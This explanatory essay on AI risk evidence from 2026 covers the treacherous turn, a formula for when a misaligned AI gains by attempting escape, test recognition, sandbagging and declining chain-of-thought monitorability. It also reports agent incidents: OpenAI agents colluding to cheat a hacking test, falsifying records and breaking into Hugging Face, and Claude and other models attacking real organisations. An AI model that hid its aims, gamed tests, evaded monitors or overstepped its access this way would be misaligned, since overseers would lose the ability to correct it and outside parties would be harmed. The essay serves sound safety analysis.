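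TasteVal also doesn't test the choice of what to study, the part of Etzioni's first warning sign that has not fully appeared. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI proposals with the work researchers later published, and found that models got the broad directions right but were far behind on concrete approaches. In METR's November tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models tried to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Choosing what to study could therefore be among the last research tasks that need people.

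### Thresholds for self-improvement

The three leading companies have set capability thresholds for automated AI research. OpenAI's are in its 2025 Preparedness Framework, and Cotra describes the one in Anthropic's July 2026 policy. The Google DeepMind thresholds given here are from its September 2025 framework.

| Company | Threshold | What would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | AI helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 |
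| OpenAI | Critical | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, for several months |
| Anthropic | Dramatic acceleration | Progress is, or is about to be, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI |
| Google DeepMind | Acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past |
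| Google DeepMind | Automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

Thresholds based on speed are hard to game in one respect, because they measure actual progress instead of test scores, but they give late warning. A company that progressed five times as fast as in 2024 for three months would have made fifteen months of progress at the 2024 pace by the time it confirmed the speedup. Thresholds based on ability could give earlier warning, but they rely on tests like TasteVal and share those tests' gaps.

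Anthropic set its threshold in advance, but people still disagree about whether the company has reached it. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company didn't yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research. Around the start of November, Anthropic said in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A few days later, Cotra read METR's assessment and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it.

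One difficulty is choosing the baseline. Anthropic's policy compares current progress with a time before AI contributed much, while METR's comparison period ran until October 2025, when AI was already helping. If that help had made research 1.2 times as fast, twice that pace would be 2.4 times the rate without AI. It is also unclear who should decide whether a threshold has been met. When METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 in September, it looked for signs of dramatic acceleration but did not set out to verify whether Anthropic had met any particular threshold. A company in Anthropic's position has to announce bad news about itself while it has investors to satisfy and competitors to worry about.

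Even an undisputed measure of research speed would leave out some of the skills an AI would need to escape control. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) found that agents could finish weeks of engineering work when the results were easy to check, but were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an opponent. Those weaknesses protect people for now, but none of the popular measures tracks them closely, and an AI that was good at stealth might also be able to hide that skill by deliberately doing badly on the test.

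## Would a dangerous AI misbehave early, or hide until it could succeed?

An AI that can hide its abilities by doing badly on a test may also be able to hide its aims by behaving well. If a misaligned AI knows that its developers would retrain it for misbehaving, it has a reason to behave until they can't stop it. Its behavior would then give people no warning, unless it acted too early or hid its aims badly.

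### The treacherous turn

Bostrom called this danger the *treacherous turn*. In a passage from *Superintelligence*, reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines a period in which automation causes occasional accidents, such as a driverless truck hitting oncoming traffic or a military drone firing on civilians. Engineers respond by building smarter systems, which have fewer accidents, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. Then a research group tests a much more general AI in a sealed environment. It cooperates, and its behavior improves as the researchers make it more intelligent, but when they let it out, it turns on them.

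The conclusion was correct for trucks and drones, because their accidents came from incompetence, but it fails for an AI that understands its own situation. *Treacherous Turn*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, explains why an AI's behaviour could change once it becomes capable enough. A weak AI gets more from cooperating with people than from fighting them, and it needs to look friendly so that nobody shuts it down. An AI that can take what it wants and resist shutdown no longer has either reason to cooperate.

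Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of good aims. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in five new models is dangerously misaligned, and that a well-aligned model passes a set of safety tests 99% of the time. If misaligned models are bad at hiding their aims and pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that a model is misaligned from 20% to about 2.5%. If they hide their aims well and pass the same tests 95% of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 19%.

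A treacherous turn can happen without a long deception beforehand. Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving good answers and earning money. Later it becomes clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Until then the AI had not been lying, so even a perfect lie detector would have found nothing.

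### The sordid stumble

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued in 2016 that an AI with bad values would reveal them before it was able to deceive people about them. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) named this view the *sordid stumble* in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*.

Baum and colleagues divide Bostrom's story into three stages. At low intelligence, the AI's aims hardly matter because it can only do simple, useful tasks. At intermediate intelligence, it realises that people would reprogram it if they knew its aims, and that it can pretend to have different ones. At high intelligence, it takes control. Goertzel disputes the middle stage. He thinks an AI would probably do something people dislike before it learned that they disliked it or how to fake something better. Lies quickly become complicated to keep up, and at this stage the people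 checking the AI are still cleverer than it is.

Modern language models weaken Goertzel's argument about the order of events. Before anyone gives it a task, a model built from much of the internet has been trained on text about what people disapprove of, how liars get caught and how a treacherous turn might work. It may still lie badly, but it doesn't have to discover deception by trial and error.

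An AI can also learn to mislead people gradually, without telling a clumsy early lie that would alert its overseers. Suppose a company scores a customer-service agent by how satisfied customers feel, and reassuring answers score better than accurate ones. Training then makes the agent a little more reassuring and a little less accurate each week, so there is no sudden change from honesty to deceit for its overseers to notice.

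Goertzel also thought that an AI with limited resources would find it easier to acquire human values than to fake them. *Treacherous Turn* suggests a reason to doubt this. A great many tasks reward an AI for being more capable, but few reward it for having exactly the goals a person would have. Training could therefore improve an AI's ability to deceive faster than it corrects the AI's goals.

Whether an AI's deception is caught also depends on how carefully people check. Baum and colleagues point out that an unskilled liar can succeed if nobody is checking, and that careful overseers can catch a skilled one. If a company doesn't read its logs, a failed attempt at deception there gives no warning.

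### Warnings come in degrees

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, took Bostrom's side in an online discussion some years ago. He expected that deceptive AI would by default give no warning shot, because a model with the goal of taking over the world could wait until it was able to succeed. By "warning shot" he meant a model causing obvious harm in the real world while trying to avoid detection, so deceiving researchers in a laboratory wouldn't count.

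Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, found this plausible even if AI improved without sudden jumps. But he thought people were talking past each other, because some used "warning shot" to mean a failed attempt to take over the world and others used it to mean something much smaller. He proposed ranking warning shots from very minor to very major and estimating the probability of each.

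Another participant did so. The estimates assume that AI improves gradually and that nobody has solved the problem by the time AIs with the ability to do each kind of damage are in wide use:

| Kind of warning shot | Example | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Minor harm | A cleaning robot sweeps dust under the rug, knowing its owner would object | 95% |
| Comparable to a crime | An AI that runs a company embezzles money | 90% |
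| Major damage | An AI blows up a building and hides the plan from its own users | 60% |
| Failed takeover | An AI tries to take over the world and people stop it | 20% |

These numbers are guesses, but their order makes sense. An AI that wants to control the world gains a great deal by waiting, whereas one that only wants to finish the cleaning has no reason to wait ten years to hide the dust. Hubinger could therefore be right about the most ambitious AIs even if less ambitious ones misbehave constantly. The 2026 attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, which would have been a crime if people had done it, belongs around the second row.

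### When does it pay to act early?

A simple model shows what an ambitious AI's choice depends on. Suppose a misaligned AI cares only about escaping human control for good, and that anything less is worth nothing to it. It could try now, with chance p of success, or wait until it was stronger and had chance q. While it waits, there is a chance s that its developers replace it, or retrain it so that it no longer has the same aim. If it waits, it succeeds only if it survives and then wins, which has a chance of (1 − s) × q. So it gains by acting now if

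p > (1 − s)q, or equivalently s > 1 − p/q.

If p is 5% and q is 60%, the AI should act now only if it thinks its chance of being replaced is above about 92%. An AI that wrongly believes p is 40% should act if that chance is above about 33%. What matters is what the AI believes:

| Believed chance now (p) | Believed chance later (q) | Acting now pays if s is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 92% |
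| 20% | 60% | 67% |
| 40% | 60% | 33% |
| 40% | 95% | 58% |
| 5% | 20% | 75% |

Frequent retraining raises s. A human conspirator can wait for decades, but a company may replace its best AI model within months. If the chance of replacement is 10% a month, s is 72% after one year and 92% after two. An AI that needs only one year to reach its 60% chance should wait, while one that needs two years should try now, though it will probably fail.

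Uneven ability also makes early failures more likely. An AI that is very good at breaking into computers but poor at planning may be able to begin an escape that it can't finish. If it judges its chance of success by the part it does well, it will overestimate that chance. Suppose it believes the chance is 40% when it is really 5%. If it acts on that belief, it will fail 19 times out of 20, and people will get a warning they wouldn't have had if the AI had judged its abilities more accurately.

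Overconfidence helps people only if the AI overrates its present chances more than its future ones. The fourth row of the table shows an AI that overrates both. It should wait unless its chance of being replaced is above 58%, so it is more patient than the AI in the third row. The last row shows that an AI would be less patient if it expected human defences to improve as fast as its own abilities.

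This protection is fragile because it depends on the AI's bad judgement, and developers are working hard to improve AI's judgement. Businesses want agents that can judge their own abilities accurately because they are more useful, but if such an agent is misaligned, it is also less likely to reveal itself before it could succeed.

### What the calculation leaves out

In the model, an AI loses everything when its developers replace it. Bostrom pointed out that this may not be so. An AI might accept being shut down if it expected the next version to have the same goals. It might even malfunction on purpose, in a way that led engineers to draw a comforting but false lesson and trust its successor more. If c is the chance that a replacement shares the AI's aim and can pursue it equally well, the value of waiting rises to

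(1 − s)q + scq.

If a later attempt would have a 60% chance of success (q), but the AI has a 95% chance of being replaced before then (s), the value of waiting depends on the chance that its replacement shares its aim (c). If c is zero, waiting is worth 3%, so an AI with a 5% chance of success now should act. If c is one half, waiting is worth 31.5%, and the AI should wait. Companies often build a new model by training an old one further, or by training it on text that older models wrote, so c could be well above zero. Frequent replacement therefore gives early warning only if the new models have different aims.

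The model also assumes that an AI gets nothing it values from operating under human control. But many misaligned AIs might get part of what they want by working for people, and they would lose that if they rebelled and failed. This gives them another reason to wait, or never to rebel.

The formula describes one decision, but a popular model runs millions of times a day in widely varying situations, which makes early attempts more likely. If a misaligned model misjudges its chances and tries something drastic in one run in a million, people will see attempts every day. To stay hidden, it has to hold back in almost every run, including those in which a user has confused it or given it false information.

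When developers catch a model misbehaving, they usually retrain it until the bad behaviour stops. This may correct the model's goals, or it may teach the model to avoid the particular behaviour that got it caught. Either way, the model then passes the tests. If a company repeats this with every model, it could end up selecting for the misaligned models that hide best, and the absence of visible misbehaviour would then be a bad sign despite looking reassuring.

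Finally, the model assumes an AI that plans. Most of the misbehaviour that researchers have actually seen looks less calculating than that.

### Means, motive and opportunity

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the closest look at this behaviour inside AI companies. It examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could have started a rogue deployment. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR sorted the evidence into means (what agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards).

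*Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that covers AI risk, describes how agents routinely cheated on METR's hardest tasks, mostly out of a strong drive to finish them. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. An agent that was supposed to speed up a program tampered with the timer instead. In another case, METR told Opus 4.6 to use a particular AI model, but the account had run out of credit. Opus noted that only the answers would be scored, searched online for a free model and used that.

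None of this requires a hidden plan, because training can reward successful cheating. But an agent that needs more computing power to finish its work has a reason to take some without permission, and could do so through a small rogue deployment. The very high rates of cheating come from very hard or impossible tasks, and companies report much less cheating in ordinary use. Progress in reducing it has been uneven. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 lied about finishing an impossible programming task 29% of the time, compared with 7% for its predecessor.

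The companies created the opportunity by giving many agents the same access as the employees they worked for and by leaving gaps in monitoring. METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust, so a company that looked hard for them could have shut them down.

The AI systems mainly lacked judgement. 80,000 Hours describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000, with instructions to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in four runs. An AI would need this kind of judgement for weeks to sustain a rogue deployment. Unlike a hacker, an agent in hiding has to get nearly everything right, because one serious mistake can expose it. If staying hidden takes 100 steps and each goes right 95% of the time, the chance of completing them all is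 about 0.6%. At 99% per step it is 37%, and at 99.9% it is 90%. A fairly small gain in reliability could therefore turn rogue deployments from almost hopeless to likely to last, so the period in which they fail visibly might be short.

METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. The findings cover models that companies have since replaced several times. The terms of the pilot also favoured the companies. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its information, and all could redact private details. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions. These are reasons to think that the report, if wrong, understates the problem.

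A particularly clear stumble occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. AISI gave a model a hacking test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it attempted to get into AISI's own testing systems and set off a security alert, though it did no damage. A model hiding until it could succeed wouldn't have taken that risk for a test score, so this model's behavior fits Goertzel's picture better than Bostrom's.

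The evidence shows that many AIs of 2026 misbehave early over small things. It is much weaker on whether any of them would hide a larger aim until they could succeed, because researchers can only count the misbehavior they see. A model hiding such an aim would have looked to METR and AISI like a model without one.

### Models that recognise tests

An AI that hides until it can succeed needs to know when people are checking on it. OpenAI reports that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Unrealistic data or odd tool responses can be enough to reveal the test. A model that notices may give the answer evaluators want instead of behaving as it would in ordinary use.

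A well-aligned model might recognise a test and behave no differently, so recognition is not itself a sign of bad aims. But it does make tests less informative. Suppose a misaligned model would misbehave in 1% of the situations it takes to be real. If it can't recognise tests, 1,000 of them should reveal about ten cases of misbehaviour. If it recognises 95% of them and behaves well in those, only the other 50 can reveal any misbehaviour, and there is a 60% chance that it passes all 1,000.

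A model could also hide its abilities by underperforming on purpose. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS of AISI's findings from December 2025, reports that some models could do this when researchers prompted them to. AISI had no evidence that models did so unprompted. That was reassuring a year ago, but a model that underperformed skillfully would be hard to distinguish from a weak one.

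OpenAI also monitors models during training and when its own staff use them, and uses other AI agents to look for misbehaviour. A model is less likely to mistake ordinary work for a test. But misbehaviour during ordinary work has real consequences, so this monitoring can detect a dangerous model only after the model has had a chance to do harm.

### Reasoning that people can't read

An AI's written reasoning, called its *chain of thought*, might expose a plan to behave well until it could escape, even if its behaviour didn't. The AI would have to work out the plan somewhere, and if it did so in writing, an overseer could read it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, researchers from several rival companies called this kind of oversight a new but fragile opportunity, and urged developers to consider how their decisions might damage it.

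For a time the evidence was encouraging. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, published in December 2025, found that reading a model's reasoning can catch far more misbehaviour than watching only its actions and answers. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, even when told to, which suggested they would also struggle to disguise their reasoning.

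By the end of 2026 both kinds of protection were weaker. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI are declining. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are declining faster than AISI expected when it warned of the problem in May.

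AISI measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any steps. Earlier models could solve problems that take a strong competition student up to about 6 minutes, while GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take about 40 (凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). Newer models were also better at keeping a given subject out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested models only when they were explicitly instructed to do this, so nobody knows how often it happens in ordinary use. METR found the agents of early 2026 bad at evading oversight, but AISI has found newer models better at it.

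Forty minutes is still short compared with the working week of tasks that Astra can do when it can write out its reasoning, so a long and complicated plot would probably still leave traces there. But the central decision in a treacherous turn, to behave well for now, is simple. A model that can do competition mathematics without writing out its steps can probably make that decision without writing it out either, though mathematics problems are at best a rough guide to this ability.

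In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues found that unwritten reasoning improves as a model's *perplexity* (its uncertainty about the next piece of text) falls during the first stage of training, when the model learns to predict text. Some changes to a model's internal design also improve unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results, can give it more control over what it writes, and so can training on text from other models. This finding about control undercuts a more reassuring one from March, when OpenAI found that control declined as models received more training after the first stage.

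Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity can consistently do more without writing out their reasoning, and wants every leading company to publish how the two are related in its own models. Lower perplexity is one of developers' main goals because it makes models better at almost everything. If this is right, companies will make their models more opaque as they improve them, even if they don't intend to.

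The companies' researchers dispute who is to blame. After Astra's release there were reports, which OpenAI hasn't confirmed, that the company had deliberately given up some visibility to make the model more capable. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that confused reporting could set off a race towards models nobody can monitor. People on both sides of the argument had signed the 2025 paper that asked developers to protect this kind of oversight (TNW, 2026).

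The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes extra training that encourages a model to include in its written reasoning as much information as possible about its eventual answer. The training doesn't use feedback from a monitor, so it doesn't show the model which monitor to evade. It largely restored visibility in models that researchers had deliberately made harder to read, including some trained against a monitor, and it improved ordinary models on three sets of tests. A company could use it to keep clumsy or half-formed schemes visible for longer. Testing it on a capable model with its own secret aim is much harder, because researchers would first have to know they had such a model.

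## What did the agent incidents of 2026 show?

In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents spent days discussing in writing how to cheat on a test, while nobody at the company was reading their messages. OpenAI already used AI monitors to check many agents' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on this test. About 700 of the agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents' messages and reasoning are the best evidence so far of how a large group of capable AIs behaves when people aren't watching.

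### A test that many agents couldn't pass

The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking skill. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Some of the flaws can't be used this way, which makes those tasks unintentionally impossible. The test's makers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks have this problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any of the company's models before the incident.

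Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. If OpenAI counted each task once, the agents discussed at most about 15 of the other 700.

The agents could have given up when their task was impossible, but OpenAI had trained them to persist. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of similar size that was still very poor at the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games.

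### Eleven days in July

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the attack from the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI.

Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Late on 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and left a message asking other agents for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on this improvised message board.

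Within an hour of the first message, one agent proposed a way to work out the flag for any task without breaking into anything. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, an interview with Cotra, another agent confirmed within four hours that it worked. The agents could have submitted their flags that night and received full marks. But some had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. The agents spent the following days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include.

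On 9 July a second agent, with the same impossible task but a much larger computing budget, took over the first agent's notes and began to organise the other agents. They worked on making the impossible tasks solvable, falsifying their own records and interfering with the scorer. The second agent issued about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents it recruited often passed work on to others.

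On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs at Hugging Face, which might show how the scorer worked. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to extract confidential data from Hugging Face's servers. Within hours, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. By early on 12 July the agents had administrator-level access to some of the company's systems.

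At about 01:30 that morning, a large fraction of the agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. Nobody knows why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. In all, the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the company had also gone to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI didn't know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attackers had reached OpenAI's data.

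On 19 July, an alarm about a different incident finally alerted OpenAI. According to OpenAI, agents in a separate evaluation, running on a different unreleased model, had found material that the earlier agents left behind and used it to regain administrator access to a company system. While investigating, OpenAI found the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, and it disclosed its responsibility the next day.

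Booth reports that observers called this the first real case of loss of control. For eleven days OpenAI didn't know that it needed to stop its agents, but it could still stop them and began to do so soon after the alarm, so the incident doesn't quite fit the strict meaning of the term.

### The signs that OpenAI missed

Agents had found one another before July. On 12 May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking other agents to upload it. By late May an internal team had seen an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop.

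On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded a shared service and shut it down. Staff rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board, and hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July. The leaders in charge of the response hadn't understood that agents were communicating, or why it mattered. OpenAI now accepts that some of these signs should have led to an earlier response.

As Ben Goertzel roughly predicted, the AIs stumbled long before they could do serious harm. But his argument depends on people recognising a stumble. Nearly eight weeks passed between the late-May observation and the alarm of 19 July, and the company lost most of that time because it didn't understand what the observation meant.

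Familiarity may explain some of this. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while, and that staff always tried to patch them. People who regularly saw agents escape their test environments may have seen another escape as a routine problem to fix.

### Why would separate agents cooperate?

Karnofsky's argument that human-level AIs could overpower humanity assumes that they would work together. OpenAI scored each of these agents separately, so none gained directly from another's success, but they still cooperated. Most faced the same obstacle, and a general way to fool the scorer would have helped them all.

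Some agents went further and took risks for the group. To test a new way of cheating, an agent often had to submit its answer or disable its own target program, which could ruin its chance of passing. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and also approached agents that had already seen the calculated flag and therefore expected to fail. One of these still had a large budget but reasoned that its own prospects were "already near zero" and that the sacrifice was rational.

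So the agents often gave up less than it sounds. Not every agent made a sacrifice, and the agent that began one series of these experiments backed out when its own turn came. But Wijk and colleagues also found a general inclination to help "peers", and a few agents took part even though their tasks were solvable.

OpenAI traces this habit to training. It had rewarded models for working with other agents through an official tool, and some learned to collaborate even when they were supposed to work alone. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly shared data with one another through unauthorised channels. A habit of collaborating and a common obstacle were enough for the copies to work together without a common plan against people.

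The agents also took orders from one another too readily. One paused because it recognised that running its own code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined it.

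On 11 July, agents joined quickly once others had, which is the pattern Karnofsky described in civil wars. One of his critics had expected overseers to read the AIs' mailboxes, but in this case nobody read the mailbox, although it was possible to do so.

Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes this cooperation as the most worrying part of the incident, because people are historically bad at cooperating and much slower at it. The record is more mixed, since the agents duplicated work, ignored requests to pause, got in one another's way and never achieved their main goal, a general way past the scorer. But they built tools and ran experiments that no agent could have managed alone, and they organised all of this within days.

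### Cheating that spreads

The Hugging Face records can't show whether agents joined because others had or would each have made the same choice alone. But OpenAI found that the agents began to influence one another's reasoning through their messages. It lists adopting other agents' goals as one of four patterns that contributed to the incident, along with cheating, persistence and unauthorised communication.

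A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why the number of connections matters. Suppose each agent that sees another cheat has a 40% chance of copying it. If two agents that haven't yet cheated see each cheater, an average of 0.8 of them copy it, and the cheating dies out. If three see it, the average is 1.2, and the cheating spreads. On a message board that everyone reads, hundreds of agents can see each cheater.

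This makes it risky to judge a model by testing one copy at a time. A company could find that single agents cheat in 2% of runs, then deploy a thousand of them together and see far more harm than twenty separate cheats would cause.

### What the investigators could and couldn't see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and answered seven questions they had agreed with the company. They concentrated on 7–13 July. Their work did not cover the training that produced the behaviour, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the adequacy of OpenAI's response, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

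The investigators couldn't run the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their account, though they say the company removed nothing important without an explanation. They also admit that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions.

The investigators' biggest difficulty was the amount of material, about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. This was far too much for three people to read, so they relied on AI agents to search and summarise it. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that took the investigators some time to catch, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's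 behaviour had been malicious and deceptive. The investigators didn't notice it lying, but they think they might have missed some lies.

The basic facts are still well supported. OpenAI estimates that the message data cover at least 95% of the relevant communication, and Hugging Face and OpenAI traced the intrusion independently. The agents' motives, and how well they coordinated, are less certain. The investigators worry that the AI summaries made the agents look more well-meaning and organised than they were.

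### Other agents, other targets

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into three real organisations in six of 141,006 evaluation runs. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access.

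The three models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and carried on after realising that the company was real. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it realised that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. It used a password it obtained that way to get into a security company's database. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had noticed anything.

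At first Anthropic considered these cases closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its mind. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the environment was real, and the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding events were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Anthropic now describes the model's reasoning as biased towards whatever let it continue, and its behaviour as reckless. The internal model may have stopped by luck, because in most replays it kept attacking.

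Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. In all four cases, a single copy of Claude pursued its assigned task without trying to coordinate with other agents or hide what it had done.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar accident while these reviews were under way. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

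In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

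AISI's rate of 8% is about 2,000 times Anthropic's rate of six runs in 141,006, but the two rates measure different things. AISI counted attempts in two hacking challenges with an open connection, whereas Anthropic counted successful break-ins across a very large and varied set of runs. The ratio therefore doesn't measure how dangerous the agents were relative to each other. An agent's chance of misbehaving depends so heavily on its situation that no single rate describes a model.

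Several earlier cases became known only after the Hugging Face attack. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* lists two. OpenAI agents made roughly 17,000 edits to an obscure German programming wiki, using it to share answers and ways around restrictions. Other OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software, though OpenAI says they carried out only "benign tasks" there. 80,000 Hours also mentions that agents attacked a gym booking website and an Australian government healthcare site without doing significant damage.

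| Incident | When it happened | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| RubyGems | About May | OpenAI confirmed it on 11 September |
| German wiki | May and June | Outside researchers published evidence on 4 September |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI found its own role on 20 July |
| Anthropic's four incidents | January to July | Anthropic searched old records in July and August |
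| AISI | 25–28 July | AISI noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July |

Only AISI caught its own agents during the test or as it was ending. Most of the other developers' cases were discovered weeks or months later, several because the Hugging Face attack prompted people to look. There may well be more, since 80,000 Hours reports that people are still discovering new attacks.

### "It's not gone rogue"

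*The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, who denied that the system had run amok. In his view, it had cheated to do what OpenAI asked. He spoke the day after OpenAI's disclosure, when outsiders thought that a single agent had been trying to steal the answers.

If he is right, agents should misbehave mainly when a task is broken and the usual safeguards are off. The misbehaviour should end when the task does, and better tests and training should remove most of it.

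Much of the evidence fits. Nearly all the tasks on the message board were ones no model had solved, and the attack faded when most of the agents' runs ended. OpenAI later found that running its models with the instructions and software ordinary customers get could reduce their tendency to break into outside systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. In Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

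But hundreds of the agents went beyond their own tasks and worked on other agents' problems, and some gave up their own chance of success. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that "rogue" is a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, even without any malicious goal. He added that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

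A mistaken belief that everything was part of the exercise does not excuse all of this behavior either. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 kept attacking even when it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. The newer Claude models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. Because the replays were in fact simulated, Anthropic is cautious about how far this improvement carries over to real situations.

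Other sceptics doubted the announcement itself. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told Straight Arrow that it was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" (*Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*). If OpenAI had exaggerated the incident for publicity, outside investigators should have found less than it had announced, but they found far more, including the scale of the cooperation and the false entries in the agents' records.

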